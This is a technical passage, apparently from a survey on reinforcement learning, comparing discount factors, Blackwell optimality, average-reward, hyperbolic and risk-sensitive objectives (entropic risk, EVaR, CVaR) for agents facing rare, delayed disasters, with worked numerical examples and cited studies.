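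4. Continue training after the agent has become careful, and test it regularly in the dangerous states. If it starts skipping again, it is forgetting. If it never became careful, the likely causes are the scale of the rewards or the network's ability to represent the danger.

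## Raising or replacing the discount factor

If the objective is at fault because γ is too low, the direct remedy is to raise γ, to more than about 0.9986 in the running example. But this only reduces the discounting caused by the delay. The disaster is still just as rare, and the agent has to learn about it from noisier returns.

### What a higher discount factor costs

A higher γ gives distant rewards, and their random variation, more weight in the return. Suppose the reward at each step varies independently with a standard deviation of 10. The return then has a standard deviation of about 71 at γ = 0.99 and 707 at γ = 0.9999, so an agent needs about 100 times as many runs to estimate the average return equally well. Theoretical guarantees worsen even faster. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) notes that the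 complexity of some methods that learn from samples grows with the cube of 1/(1−γ), so it rises by a factor of a million between these two values of γ.

Bootstrapping avoids the wait for complete returns, but each estimate then includes the errors in the next one. If every target is too high by 0.05, the errors add up to 5 at γ = 0.99, which equals the reward lost by taking the precaution. At γ = 0.9999, an error of 0.0005 per target adds up to the same amount. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found this build-up in agents that learn from a fixed dataset, and tuning the training settings didn't remove it. Adding up the actual rewards over several steps before bootstrapping was more promising, because information about a distant loss then passes through fewer estimates.

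In *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015) raised γ gradually while a DQN learned to play Atari games. Stopping at 0.99 worked well. In Q-bert, the average score after 20 million steps was 13,031, compared with 7,960 when γ was fixed at 0.99. When γ kept rising past 0.99, the network greatly overestimated its future rewards and its scores fell sharply.

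A low γ can also help an agent that has little data. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that for several learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regulariser, a term that discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its data. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that a lower γ works better when the dataset is small or covers few situations. It also shows that a lower γ can act as a form of pessimism, which helps when the uncertain future holds rewards, because the agent counts on them less. But if the future holds a loss of 10,000, a lower γ is optimistic, because it shrinks the weight of that loss. Evidence of a rare, late disaster is also sparse and concerns the distant future, and this regulariser suppresses that kind of evidence.

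A high γ doesn't always harm learning. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) found that training in simulated eleven-a-side football was faster and more stable with γ = 1 than with 0.995 or 0.99.

Some robot safety methods replace the sum of rewards with the worst future value of a danger signal, but they face the same conflict. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, describe the usual equation for such a value, where the signal ℓ is positive when the robot is unsafe:

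V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ max{ℓ(s), V(s′)}

The value becomes accurate only as γ approaches 1, but γ must stay below 1 for training to be stable. Suppose the signal stays at −0.5 until a violation raises it to 0.1 after T steps. The equation gives a starting value of −0.5 + 0.6γᵀ. At γ = 0.99, this is negative, which means safe, whenever the violation is more than 18 steps away. Chen and colleagues instead look ahead a random number of steps, which lets them lengthen the lookahead without losing stability. They report more accurate warnings for humanoid robots.

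Discounting instead errs towards caution when safety means reaching a target without failing on the way, because it shrinks the credit for reaching the target. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that this holds for any γ below 1.

### Experiments that vary γ

Experiments with different discount factors usually report returns, and few count failures. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported both for agents trained to balance a pole on a cart with γ at 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995, with 10 random seeds each. The discount factor had no significant effect on the number of safety violations or on the final return.

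This is what the break-even rule predicts for a short failure delay. A fall 20 steps away keeps 67 per cent of its weight at γ = 0.98 and 90 per cent at 0.995, so all three agents have a strong incentive to prevent it. In the bearing study, where failures were hundreds of steps away, raising γ to 0.999 also barely reduced the number of failures, but that agent had probably failed to learn.

An agent can earn high returns and still fail in important ways. In one task from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, an agent earned 40 points for reaching a goal and lost 0.1 points for entering any of 40 lava cells. Returns were highest with effective horizons of 32 to 512 steps and lower with γ = 1. But an agent could enter every lava cell once and lose only 4 points, so the returns are a poor measure of how well it avoided lava.

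Raising γ can also change an agent's behavior abruptly. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested a planning agent that could take a small reward at every step or wait for a much larger one. At γ of 0.4 or less, it always took the small reward, for a total of 792. At 0.6 or more, it waited and received 33,000, and at 0.5 it wavered between the two. An engineer who tried only values up to 0.4 would have concluded that γ made no difference.

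None of these experiments includes a disaster that is both rare and hundreds of steps away, so the case for raising γ to avoid such disasters rests mainly on theory.

### When a higher γ makes the agent less careful

Behaviour can also change back and forth as γ rises. Suppose a precaution costs 5 now and prevents an expected loss of 8 at step 20. It needs an overhaul costing 20 at step 300 and prevents another expected loss of 30 at step 2,000. Without discounting, its net benefit is 13.

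| γ | Net discounted benefit | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.6 | takes the precaution |
| 0.999 | −7.9 | skips it |
| 0.9999 | 8.1 | takes it |

At γ = 0.99, the agent takes the precaution because of the early loss and gives the overhaul almost no weight. At 0.999, it counts most of the overhaul but little of the late loss, and at 0.9999 it counts nearly everything. A designer who raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to improve safety would make this agent less safe.

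The number of such reversals has no general limit. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, prove that for any even number of values of γ between 0 and 1, there is a decision problem with two policies in which the best policy changes at exactly those values. The running example has only one switch because the precaution lowers reward at the start and every later difference in reward favours it. For any such precaution, raising γ can only strengthen the case for it.

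### Blackwell optimality

In any one problem with finitely many states and actions, the reversals eventually stop as γ approaches 1. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every such problem has a policy that is best, or tied for best, for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal.

The proof uses the fact that the value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is therefore also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or crosses zero only finitely many times. Since there are finitely many policies, there is a last crossing, beyond which the ranking never changes. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the γ beyond which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. In the running example it is about 0.9986.

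We calculated that number from the probability, size and delay of the loss, which designers seldom know. With a delay of 50,000 steps instead of 500, the Blackwell discount factor would be about 0.999986. A general bound requires only the number of states, the largest reward and the precision of the rewards and probabilities, but it can be far higher than necessary. For the can-collecting robot, whose optimal policy stays the same above γ = 5/7, Grand-Clément and Petrik's formula gives a γ within about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ of 1, while the newer bound from Allamigeon and colleagues gives only 0.996.

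Even the newer bound grows exponentially with the number of states. If we model the running example with one state for each of the 500 steps, the bound requires a γ within about 10⁻¹⁶⁵¹ of 1. Only special cases, such as tasks with a single reward at the end, have simple and usable bounds.

Some problems need a γ extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one that, when written in terms of rewards to maximise, describes a rare accident. An agent can do nothing, or earn 1 by taking an action that sometimes starts a chain of mishaps. Each mishap has a 1 in 10 chance of following the one before, and otherwise the agent returns to the start. If the whole chain occurs, the agent loses 1 at every step forever. With three mishaps, the chance of the whole chain is 1 in 1,000, and the agent refuses the action only if γ is above about 0.999. With six, the chance is 1 in a million and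 γ must be above about 0.999999.

A permanent loss of 1 per step has a discounted total of about 1/(1−γ), which is also the effective horizon. If an accident with probability p causes such a loss, the horizon must be about 1/p steps for the expected discounted loss to reach about 1. For permanent losses, then, the rarer the accident, the closer γ must be to 1, even if the accident would come soon.

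An agent that learns from experience can't calculate the threshold, and *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) points out that setting γ much too close to 1 slows convergence. Designers who know the delay and how much reward the precaution gives up can at least check whether a proposed γ satisfies the break-even rule.

### Average reward

Designers can also drop discounting. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* argues that they should do so in robotics, where a discount factor has little engineering meaning. The paper proves that if a robot can either reach its goal or travel in a loop, there are always some costs and some discount factor for which the optimal policy never reaches the goal. In its example, a robot circles forever instead of incurring a cost of 15 to reach the goal. The simplest remedy is to let the robot stop at the goal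 and incur no further cost. Its total cost is then finite without discounting, and the optimal policy goes to the goal.

For tasks that never end, the usual alternative is the average reward per step over an unlimited future. This average also gives every step equal weight, but it is unaffected by anything that happens only a finite number of times. If the system in the running example continues forever after the loss, neither the cost of 5 nor the loss of 10,000 changes the long-run average. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer either choice, even if the loss is certain.

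If the disaster shuts down a system that receives a reward of 10 per step, skipping the precaution lowers the expected average reward from 10 to 9.99. The agent then takes the precaution, but it would do so even if the precaution caused a one-time loss of a billion in reward, because a single loss never affects the average.

Maximising average reward works well when the agent faces the same decision repeatedly. If the choice in the running example comes up every 1,000 steps, taking the precaution lowers the average reward by 0.005 per step, and skipping it lowers the average by 0.01. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) explains that if the agent returns to every state again and again, maximising the average is equivalent to Blackwell optimality and there is no γ to tune. The agent can't keep returning to every state if a disaster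 can't be undone.

Repeated losses can also leave the long-run average unchanged if they become steadily less frequent. Suppose an agent loses 10,000 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After a million steps it has lost 10 million, yet its average loss per step tends to zero. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that a policy with the best possible average can fall behind in total reward without limit in this way.

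The standard fix, bias optimality, uses a second criterion to choose between policies with the same average. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes it as subtracting the average from each step's cost and adding up what remains. In the running example, this leaves 5 for taking the precaution and 10 for skipping it, so the agent takes it. But the average still comes first, so an agent would still accept any one-time loss to remove the slightest chance of a permanent one. Blackwell optimality has the same property. If designers expect a system to run for a million steps, an undiscounted total over those steps expresses their judgement better than either criterion.

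A robot that maximizes average reward can also fail to reach its goal. Suppose the circling robot returns to its starting point after each arrival and begins again. Circling earns an average reward of −1 per step, or −6 over six steps, while the trip to the goal earns −15 over six steps, including the return. The robot therefore makes the trip only if it receives a bonus of more than 9 for each arrival.

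### Discounting as a chance of dying

The survival reading of γ treats 1−γ as the chance that the run ends at the next step. This seems to justify discounting without any preference for earlier rewards. A system with a 1 per cent chance of being switched off at each step for outside reasons has less than a 1 per cent chance of running for another 500 steps. A loss that far ahead that could hurt only a running system therefore deserves little weight, and an agent with γ = 0.99 is right to skip a precaution against it.

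This works only for hazards that the agent can't influence. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* models a hazard that is set by chance at the start of a run and doesn't depend on what the agent does. A danger that does depend on the agent's actions belongs in the transition probabilities, so that the agent can compare a safe action with a risky one. If designers lower γ because the agent might cause a disaster, they reduce the weight of that disaster and give the agent less reason to prevent it.

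The equivalence between discounting and a chance of shutdown also requires that a shutdown prevent the loss. Suppose a program damages a customer's records 500 steps after the agent skips a check. Switching off the agent in the meantime doesn't save the records, so the chance that the agent will be switched off is no reason to discount the damage. The equivalence also assumes a risk-neutral agent.

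### Hyperbolic discounting

A constant γ corresponds to a hazard that the agent knows exactly. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* builds on a result by Sozou (1998) for an agent that is uncertain about the hazard rate λ. If small rates are more likely than large ones, following an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving t steps is

∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1 / (1 + kt)

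This is hyperbolic discounting, and the paper cites evidence that people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount roughly this way. The weight falls more slowly at long delays because a system that has survived a long time probably faces a low hazard.

The next table applies both kinds of discounting to the running example at different delays. It uses γ = 0.99 and k = 0.01, which correspond to the same average hazard. The last two columns show how large the loss must be for the agent to take the precaution.

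| Delay | Geometric weight | Hyperbolic weight | Loss needed, geometric | Loss needed, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 13,700 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.17 | 761,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.000043 | 0.091 | 116 million | 55,000 |
| 5,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻²² | 0.020 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 255,000 |

With hyperbolic weights, the loss needed to justify the precaution grows in proportion to 1 + kt rather than exponentially, so designers could offset a long delay with a penalty of manageable size. But at a delay of 500 steps, the expected loss of 10 counts for only 1.7, and the agent still skips the precaution. The agent takes the precaution only if k is below 0.002.

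Hyperbolic discounting can also make an agent abandon its plans. Suppose the agent must choose at step 500 whether to take a precaution against a possible loss at step 1,000. At the start, it discounts the precaution's penalty of 5 to 0.83 and the expected loss to 0.91, so it plans to take the precaution. At step 500, the penalty is no longer discounted and the expected loss is discounted to only 1.7, so the agent skips the precaution.

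An agent that was really uncertain about the hazard would not reverse its plan. After surviving 500 steps, it would lower its estimate of the average hazard from 0.01 to about 0.0017. The discounted expected loss would then be 5.5, and the agent would take the precaution as planned. The reversal happens because the agent applies the same hyperbolic weights afresh at every step and so ignores its own survival as evidence about the hazard.

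To train such agents, *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* uses the fact that a hyperbolic weight is an average of many geometric ones. A network learns a separate value for each of several discount factors, and the agent combines these values. Learning values for several horizons at once often improved game scores, even without hyperbolic discounting.

### Discount factors that depend on the state

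The discount factor can also vary with the state and action. Pitis derives this form from seven axioms about rational choice. The axioms allow the factor to exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

Pitis illustrates the need for a varying discount factor with an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The agent can jump down to a lower path but can't climb up. Staying on the high path has a value of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Pitis also assigns values to routes with jumps, and no model with one state per path and a fixed γ can reproduce all of these values. With γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the best policy give the middle path a higher value than the high one. However, Pitis also proves that there is always a model with a fixed γ below 1 that gives the optimal policy its correct value. A varying discount factor may make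 preferences easier to state, but a fixed one with suitable rewards can lead to the same best behaviour.

In the running example, designers might set γ to 1 for the 500 steps after the agent skips the precaution, so that the loss keeps its full weight. This can backfire if the agent also earns ordinary rewards. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99 everywhere else, future rewards are worth 100 if the agent takes the precaution and about 600 if it skips it, so the agent skips the precaution to avoid the discount. To prevent this, the designers would have to remove the discount for 500 steps after either choice.

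They could also split the reward and discount only the ordinary part. The full expected loss of 10 then outweighs the 5, whatever γ applies to the ordinary part. But using two discount factors can again produce plans that the agent later abandons. If a precaution will reduce ordinary reward by 15 in 100 steps' time, that reduction counts for only 5.5 today, so the agent plans to take the precaution. When the time comes, the reduction counts for the full 15, which is more than the expected loss of 10, and the agent refuses.

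Recent methods try to learn the discount factor instead of fixing it. *AdaGamma* (2026) lets it vary by state, with low values where a short horizon is enough and high values where distant consequences matter. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* combines value estimates for ten discount factors and learns how much weight to give each. In its third task, the learned weights favoured unsuitable discount factors in about half of the runs. Such methods can adapt only to consequences that appear in training, so an agent that has never encountered the loss at step 500 has no evidence that the states before it need a higher discount factor.

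## Risk-averse objectives based on exponential utility

Raising the discount factor gives late disasters more weight, but the agent still maximizes average return. Designers who fear one huge loss more than many small losses with the same total need an objective that also accounts for how much returns vary. Training agents on such objectives is called risk-sensitive reinforcement learning.

### Entropic risk

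Most people prefer a certain 50 to a 5 per cent chance of 1,000, although both are worth 50 on average. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, use this choice to introduce risk aversion, and trace its use in decision processes to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson. The score that grew out of that work, and still the most common one, is entropic risk. For a random return X it is

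ERM_β[X] = −(1/β) · log E[exp(−βX)]

The exponential turns each return into a penalty that grows faster and faster as the return falls. The formula averages these penalties, and the logarithm converts the average back into units of reward. The resulting score is the guaranteed return that the agent values as much as the gamble. The parameter β sets the degree of risk aversion. As β approaches 0, the score approaches the expected return, and as β grows without limit, it approaches the worst possible return. For small β, the score is roughly the expected return minus β/2 times the variance.

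If the loss in the running example came at once, the agent would give up as much as

(1/β) · log(1 + 0.001 · (exp(10,000β) − 1))

to avoid it. This price is 10 for β close to 0, 17 for β = 0.0001 and 3,137 for β = 0.001, so a small error in β can turn mild caution into an extreme kind.

The right β also depends on the units of reward. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, point out that an agent with a fixed β may prefer one gamble when profit is measured in dollars and another when the same profit is measured in cents. If all rewards are multiplied by 100, β therefore has to be divided by 100 to keep the agent's preferences the same.

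The exponential has to apply to the whole return, because applying it to each reward separately misses losses that build up. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (Osogami, 2012) compares paying $1,000 today for sure with a 4.75 per cent chance of having to pay $1,000 a day for 20 days. The second option costs only $950 on average, but a cautious person may reject it for fear of losing $20,000. No utility function applied to each day's payment separately can express this preference, whatever the discount factor, because no single payment exceeds $1,000.

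### Why the aversion fades

The Bellman equation relies on two properties of the average. We can average in stages, first over what happens after the next step and then over the next step itself, and we can move a constant such as γ outside the average. Entropic risk has the first property but lacks the second. Hau and colleagues found a substitute. For any positive constant c,

ERM_β[cX] = c · ERM_βc[X]

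The left side is, by definition, −(1/β) · log E[exp(−βcX)]. Multiplying and dividing by c gives c · (−(1/(βc)) · log E[exp(−(βc)X)]), which is the right side. The constant can therefore move outside if the risk aversion changes from β to βc.

Now apply this to the return, which equals the first reward r₀ plus γ times the return G₁ from the next step onwards. If r₀ is known, it simply adds to the score, so

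ERM_β[r₀ + γG₁] = r₀ + γ · ERM_βγ[G₁]

The agent values everything from step 1 onwards with an aversion of βγ. The same argument at the next step gives βγ², and at step t it gives βγᵗ. The Bellman equation for the best policy becomes

v_t(s) = max over a of ERM_βγᵗ[r(s, a) + γ · v_{t+1}(s′)]

Discounting therefore reduces both the size of a late disaster and the aversion to it. The mean-variance approximation shows the same effect. At γ = 0.99, a delay of 500 steps divides the expected loss by about 152 and the variance by 152 squared, or about 23,000.

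### One parameter for two problems

The next table shows the most that an agent with γ = 0.99 would give up now to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10,000.

| β | Loss comes at once | Loss comes 500 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.066 |
| 0.0001 | 17 | 0.066 |
| 0.001 | 3,137 | 0.068 |
| 0.01 | 9,309 | 0.093 |
| 0.098 | 9,930 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 9,993 | 59 |
| no limit | 10,000 | 66 |

The agent takes the precaution in the running example only if β is at least about 0.098. With that β, it would give up 9,930, almost as much as the loss itself, to avoid the same chance of an immediate loss. It would even give up 5 to remove a 1 in 10⁴²⁵ chance of an immediate loss, so it would hardly do anything that carried a visible risk.

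The last row shows that no β can make up for a long enough delay. An agent that considers only the worst case still counts the loss at its discounted size of 66. After a delay of more than 756 steps, the discounted loss is smaller than 5, and the agent skips the precaution however risk-averse it is.

Adjusting both γ and β works much better. With γ = 0.9999 and β = 0.0001, the agent would give up 17 to avoid the immediate risk and 16 to avoid the delayed one. Designers can use γ to correct for the delay and β to express how much they fear a rare, large loss.

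Hau and colleagues also study entropic value at risk (EVaR), for which designers choose a level α instead of β. The measure then uses whichever β gives the highest value of ERM_β[X] + (log α)/β. EVaR is similar to CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of runs, but slightly more pessimistic. Doubling every loss doubles the EVaR, so the delay shrinks the loss only once. At α of about 0.77, the agent gives up 5 to avoid the delayed loss and 761 to avoid the immediate one. While 761 is far less than 9,930, it is still 76 times the average loss. Any measure that grows in proportion to the losses and gives 5 for the delayed loss also gives 761 for the immediate one, because the discount on size still applies.

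### From caution to risk neutrality

Fading risk aversion also affects dangers that cause immediate losses. Suppose that at every step the agent faces a new, independent 1 in 1,000 chance of immediately losing 10,000, and that it can remove this risk by giving up 15. With β = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, the agent takes this precaution for the first 27 steps and never again. The danger and the precaution are unchanged, but the agent's risk aversion has fallen to about three-quarters of its initial value, and it would now give up slightly less than 15 to avoid the risk.

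Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, describe a repeated lottery with a prize of 7. In each round, which lasts two steps, the agent can pay 1 for an 80 per cent chance of winning, play for free with a 50 per cent chance, or receive 1 and play with a 20 per cent chance. Paying for the better odds has the highest average return. With γ = 0.95 and β = 1, the best policy is to take the 1 in the first four rounds and pay for the better odds after that. This policy scores 22.8, while the best policy that never changes scores 21.4.

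They also prove that if a problem has finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy stops changing after a fixed number of steps. They found a false inequality in an earlier proof of this result. They further show that, for any γ, a policy with the best average return remains optimal over a range of β next to 0, so a little risk aversion may have no effect. In the running example, this range is from 0 to about 0.098.

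Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) prove in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that agents with many utility functions other than the exponential also rank actions more and more like a risk-neutral agent as time passes. The result requires that the utility function be smooth and strictly increasing with a bounded second derivative, that rewards be bounded, and that the discount weights have a finite sum. Geometric weights have a finite sum, but the simple hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + kt) don't.

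For entropic risk, they extend a bound by Hau and colleagues on how much an agent loses by switching to a risk-neutral policy at step T. The loss is at most

β · R² · D² / 8

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest reward and D is the sum of all discount weights from step T onwards. With γ = 0.99, β = 0.098 and rewards that span 10,000, switching after about 1,160 steps lowers the score by at most 1. Hau and colleagues use this to save computation, since the algorithm has to plan with risk aversion only up to step T. But it also means that by the agent's own standard, caution after that point is worth almost nothing. If designers want a machine to be as careful in its second year as in its first, this objective doesn't express what they want.

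Moghimi and colleagues use a small grid world to show that an agent's attitudes to time and to risk can be set separately. The agent moves only up or right and chooses one of six targets, which lie 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 moves away. The nearest target gives a reward of 40 or 0 with equal probability, the second 70 or 0, the third 40 or 10, the fourth a certain 20, the fifth 70 or 20, and the sixth 40 or 30. The agent chooses a different target under each of the six combinations of three attitudes to risk and two kinds of discounting.

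| Objective | Geometric, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 4 moves: 70 or 0 | 2 moves: 40 or 0 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.5 | 6 moves: 40 or 10 | 10 moves: 70 or 20 |
| Entropic risk, β = 1.5 | 8 moves: 20 for certain | 12 moves: 40 or 30 |

Hyperbolic weights fall faster than geometric ones at first and more slowly later. Switching to them makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and both risk-averse agents a more distant one. A designer therefore can't predict the effect of a new discount function without knowing the agent's attitude to risk. However, the example has no rare outcomes, and at γ = 0.8 a reward 500 steps away would have practically no weight.

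### A preference that reverses as time passes

With geometric discounting, a risk-neutral agent keeps to its plans. Osogami shows that a risk-averse agent may not. The agent has to choose between two possible payments:

- X is a 30 per cent chance of having to pay $1,000 in one year.
- Y is a 10 per cent chance of having to pay $2,000 in two years.

The discount factor is 0.92 per year and β is 0.001. Today the entropic cost is about 373 for X and 367 for Y, so the agent prefers Y. If it learns nothing new for a year and compares them again just before it would find out whether X is due, the cost is about 415 for X and 425 for Y, so it prefers X. The preference reverses even though only the date has changed. This is time-inconsistency, meaning that a plan that was best at the start is no longer best when the agent reconsiders it later.

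The reversal happens because the agent starts again with the full β after a year. The equation from Hau and colleagues would lower β to 0.00092 by then, and the costs would be about 406 for X and 399 for Y, so the agent would keep its choice. A risk-averse agent can therefore be consistent if it keeps track of time and lowers β as time passes. Applying the full β at every step keeps the agent cautious, but it may then abandon its plans.

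As with hyperbolic discounting, the agent might skip an easy precaution today because it plans to take a different one next year, and then abandon that plan.

### Nested risk measures

One reply to time-inconsistency is to apply the risk measure afresh at every step. The agent first scores the last step, then treats that score as a reward when it scores the step before, and so on back to the present. The result is a nested, or recursive, risk measure, and a static measure is one that scores the whole return at once. With entropic risk, the nested Bellman equation is

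V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · ERM_β[V(s′)] }

The aversion β is now the same at every step, so a fixed policy can be optimal and remain so at later steps. Osogami proves that the approach works for any risk measure with three properties: an outcome that is certain to be worse never gets a better score, adding a known amount to every outcome changes the score by that amount, and multiplying every outcome by a constant multiplies the score by that constant. CVaR has all three, but entropic risk lacks the last, which is why the equation above keeps γ outside the risk measure.

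Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz compare the nested and static versions in an example from a 1976 paper by Jaquette. Every two steps, the agent chooses between a risky gamble that gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability and a safer one that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. The average reward is 2 for the risky gamble and 1.4 for the safer one. With γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the static agent takes the safer gamble once and the risky one from then on, while the nested agent always takes the safer one. The average discounted return is 2.07 for the static policy, 1.87 for the nested policy and 2.67 for a risk-neutral policy.

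A serious drawback of nested measures is that the score depends on when the agent learns what will happen, even if it can do nothing with the information. Suppose a light in the running example shows, right after the agent skips the precaution, whether the loss will come. With β = 0.098, a nested agent would give up about 5.2 to avoid the risk. Without the light, chance decides the outcome only when the loss is due, and the agent would give up about 65. The possible returns and their probabilities are the same in both cases. Designers who tune β on a simulator with early warnings could therefore get an agent that behaves very differently in a world without them.

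In experiments by Hau and colleagues, a nested entropic agent did worse than a risk-neutral one in four of five small tasks, including two inventory problems and a machine-replacement problem. In one inventory problem, the nested agent scored 24.9, the risk-neutral one 40.6 and their method 67.4. The comparison favours their method, though, because the agents were scored by static EVaR, which that method maximises, and because they chose the nested agent's β arbitrarily.

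Mortensen and Talebi (2026) argue for the nested version in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*. A static measure can let the agent enter very dangerous states as long as the risk of the whole run remains acceptable, whereas a nested measure discourages this at every step. They add that this extra caution can be desirable or excessive, depending on the task.

They also show that nested entropic risk can be extremely hard to learn. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst-case number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to exp(β/(1−γ)). With β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000 at γ = 0.99 and about 10⁴³ at γ = 0.999. For a risk-neutral agent, the same change in γ multiplies the number of samples by only 1,000. Many tasks will be far easier than the worst case, but the bound is a reason for caution about combining a long horizon with strong risk aversion.

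Risk aversion doesn't make up for missing data either. If an agent estimates the entropic risk of skipping from 300 skips, none of which led to the loss, its estimate is 0 for every β, because the exponential can magnify only losses that appear in the data.

### A chance of ending is different from a discount

For a risk-neutral agent, discounting by γ can represent a probability of 1−γ that the run ends at each step. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) show in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* that for risk-averse agents, discounting and random termination can lead to very different policies.

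Their simplest example has one state, one action and a reward of −0.2 per step. With γ = 0.9 and no chance of ending, the discounted return is always −2, so β has no effect. Replacing the discount with a 10 per cent chance of ending at each step also gives an average return of −2, but a run that lasts 50 steps loses 10. The entropic score of this version is −3.7 at β = 0.4 and −6.1 at β = 0.5. From about β = 0.53 it is minus infinity, because the exponential penalty for long runs grows faster than their probability falls.

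In the running example, the result depends heavily on whether γ = 0.99 is treated as a discount or as a 1 per cent chance per step that something shuts the system down and so prevents the loss. If it is a chance of shutdown, the agent faces a 1 in 152,000 chance of losing the full 10,000. With β = 0.098, it would give up 9,878 to avoid this risk, compared with 5 under discounting. Designers would have to lower β to about 0.0006 to make it give up only 5. The gap arises because entropic risk responds most strongly to the size of a loss, which discounting reduces, whereas a chance of shutdown only makes the loss unlikely.

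Designers who chose γ to represent real shutdowns should therefore put the shutdowns into the transition probabilities before adding risk aversion. Otherwise the agent will treat a rare catastrophe as a small loss.

### Risk aversion without discounting

Su and colleagues propose dropping the discount and applying entropic risk or EVaR to the total reward. With γ = 1, the risk aversion βγᵗ stays at β throughout the run. They prove that there is then an optimal policy that doesn't change over time, and that standard methods such as value iteration or linear programming can find it. Their proof allows rewards of both signs, while earlier work on similar objectives required rewards to be all positive or all negative.

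The result requires the process to be transient and the best achievable score to be finite. A process is transient if, under every fixed policy, the agent visits each non-final state a finite number of times on average, so the run is certain to end. The example with a reward of −0.2 meets the first condition for every β but fails the second once β reaches 0.53. Both conditions hold if every run has a maximum length and rewards are bounded, but a system that is supposed to run forever doesn't meet the first.

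They tested the method on a gambler who can bet any part of a starting capital, with a 68 per cent chance of winning each bet, and can stop at any time. The game also ends if the gambler reaches 7 or goes broke, which gives a reward of −1. At an EVaR level α of 0.2, the best policy is to stop at once. At 0.4, the gambler bets 1 at a time but stops when only 1 is left, and at 0.9 the gambler makes larger bets and sometimes loses everything. Each policy depends only on the current capital, so designers can see at which levels of capital the agent will risk going broke.

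In the running example, an agent with γ = 1 and β = 0.0001 would give up 17 to avoid the risk, whether the loss is one step away or 500. It would also give up 15 for the precaution at every step of a long run, not just the first 27.

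## Optimising the worst cases with conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs. At α = 5 per cent, for example, it is the average over the worst 5 per cent. This makes α easier to explain than the parameter β of entropic risk, which gives designers no simple way to tell how much caution it will produce. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes CVaR as a gold standard in banking regulation.

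### Value at risk and CVaR

Value at risk at level α, or VaR, is the return that marks off the worst fraction α of runs. If the VaR at 5 per cent is −20, about 5 per cent of runs end with a return of −20 or less. CVaR averages the returns within that fraction, which is the same as averaging the VaR over all levels from 0 to α:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u du

At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary expected return, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the worst possible return. Some authors instead state the share of runs they leave out, so Pérez Mendoza and Godin write 0.999 for an α of 0.1 per cent.

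In the running example, an agent that skips the precaution gets a return of 0 in 999 out of 1,000 runs. Its VaR at 5 per cent is therefore 0, however large the loss in the remaining run. CVaR reflects the loss because it averages everything below the threshold.

### The CVaR of a single disaster

Suppose a run brings a loss of L after T steps with probability p, and a return of 0 otherwise. If α is larger than p, the worst fraction α contains all the disasters, which make up a share p/α of it, and harmless runs make up the rest. If α is p or smaller, it contains only disasters. This gives

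CVaR_α = −min(p/α, 1) · γᵀ · L

A precaution that lowers the return by c and removes the danger has a CVaR of −c. The agent takes it only if c is smaller than min(p/α, 1) · γᵀ · L, which is the break-even rule with p replaced by the larger probability min(p/α, 1). The table shows the largest c the agent would accept in the running example.

| α | No discounting | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0.066 |
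| 5% | 200 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 66 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 66 |

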